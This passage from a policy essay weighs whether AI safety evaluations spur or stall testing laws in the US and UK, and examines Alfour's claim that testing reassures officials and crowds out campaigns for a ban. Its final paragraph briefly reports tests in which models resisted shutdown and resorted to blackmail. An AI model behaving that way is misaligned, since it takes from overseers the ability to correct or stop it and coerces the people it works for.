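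American legislators seldom seem to cite a particular evaluation when they argue for a law. California's Jerry McNerney, who wrote the state's new law on verification organisations, warned of models that could "cause havoc with banking, with our infrastructure", but he didn't cite a test. British MPs have been more specific. When Charlie Maynard challenged the voluntary system in July, he cited UK AISI's incomplete tests of three named models. He argued that a law was needed because the testers had lacked the time and power to do their job.

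Neither findings nor accidents have yet produced a federal law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The Democrats then won both chambers in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. If Congress passes a testing law in 2027, the election may be a bigger reason than any evaluation.

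Lau and colleagues also describe a new AI safety caucus in the House, which plans to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. Its members are at least preparing for more accidents.

### Reassurance and crowding out

The best evidence for Alfour's claim about reassurance comes from Britain. When Kanishka Narayan defended the absence of a testing law in July, his main argument for waiting was the early access that developers had voluntarily given UK AISI. But Britain might not have passed a law even without the institute, since he also argued that the country couldn't stop dangerous models anyway. The institute's warning to the prime minister in November also wasn't reassuring.

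There is no evidence that evaluations crowd out work on legislation. Alfour gives no figures for how much money or how many people have moved from campaigns to testing. He would also need to know where they would have gone otherwise, since an engineer who builds hacking tests might have joined a developer rather than lobbied Parliament. Leicht's complaint about shared funders suggests that funding for evaluators and for policy work has often grown together. However, the policy groups he describes want laws based on evaluations, while Alfour wants a ban.

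Alfour's own experience is also mixed. He writes that ControlAI has found a public warning from leading experts more useful than evaluators' technical results. But when it does use such results, it now tends to choose the research group Palisade's report on models that resist being shut down, or Anthropic's findings on models that resort to blackmail. Both came from tests, so even a campaign for a ban needs someone to run tests. Funders' grant records and the later careers of people who leave evaluation could show whether testing draws resources away from such campaigns, but neither Alfour nor his critics have presented such evidence.
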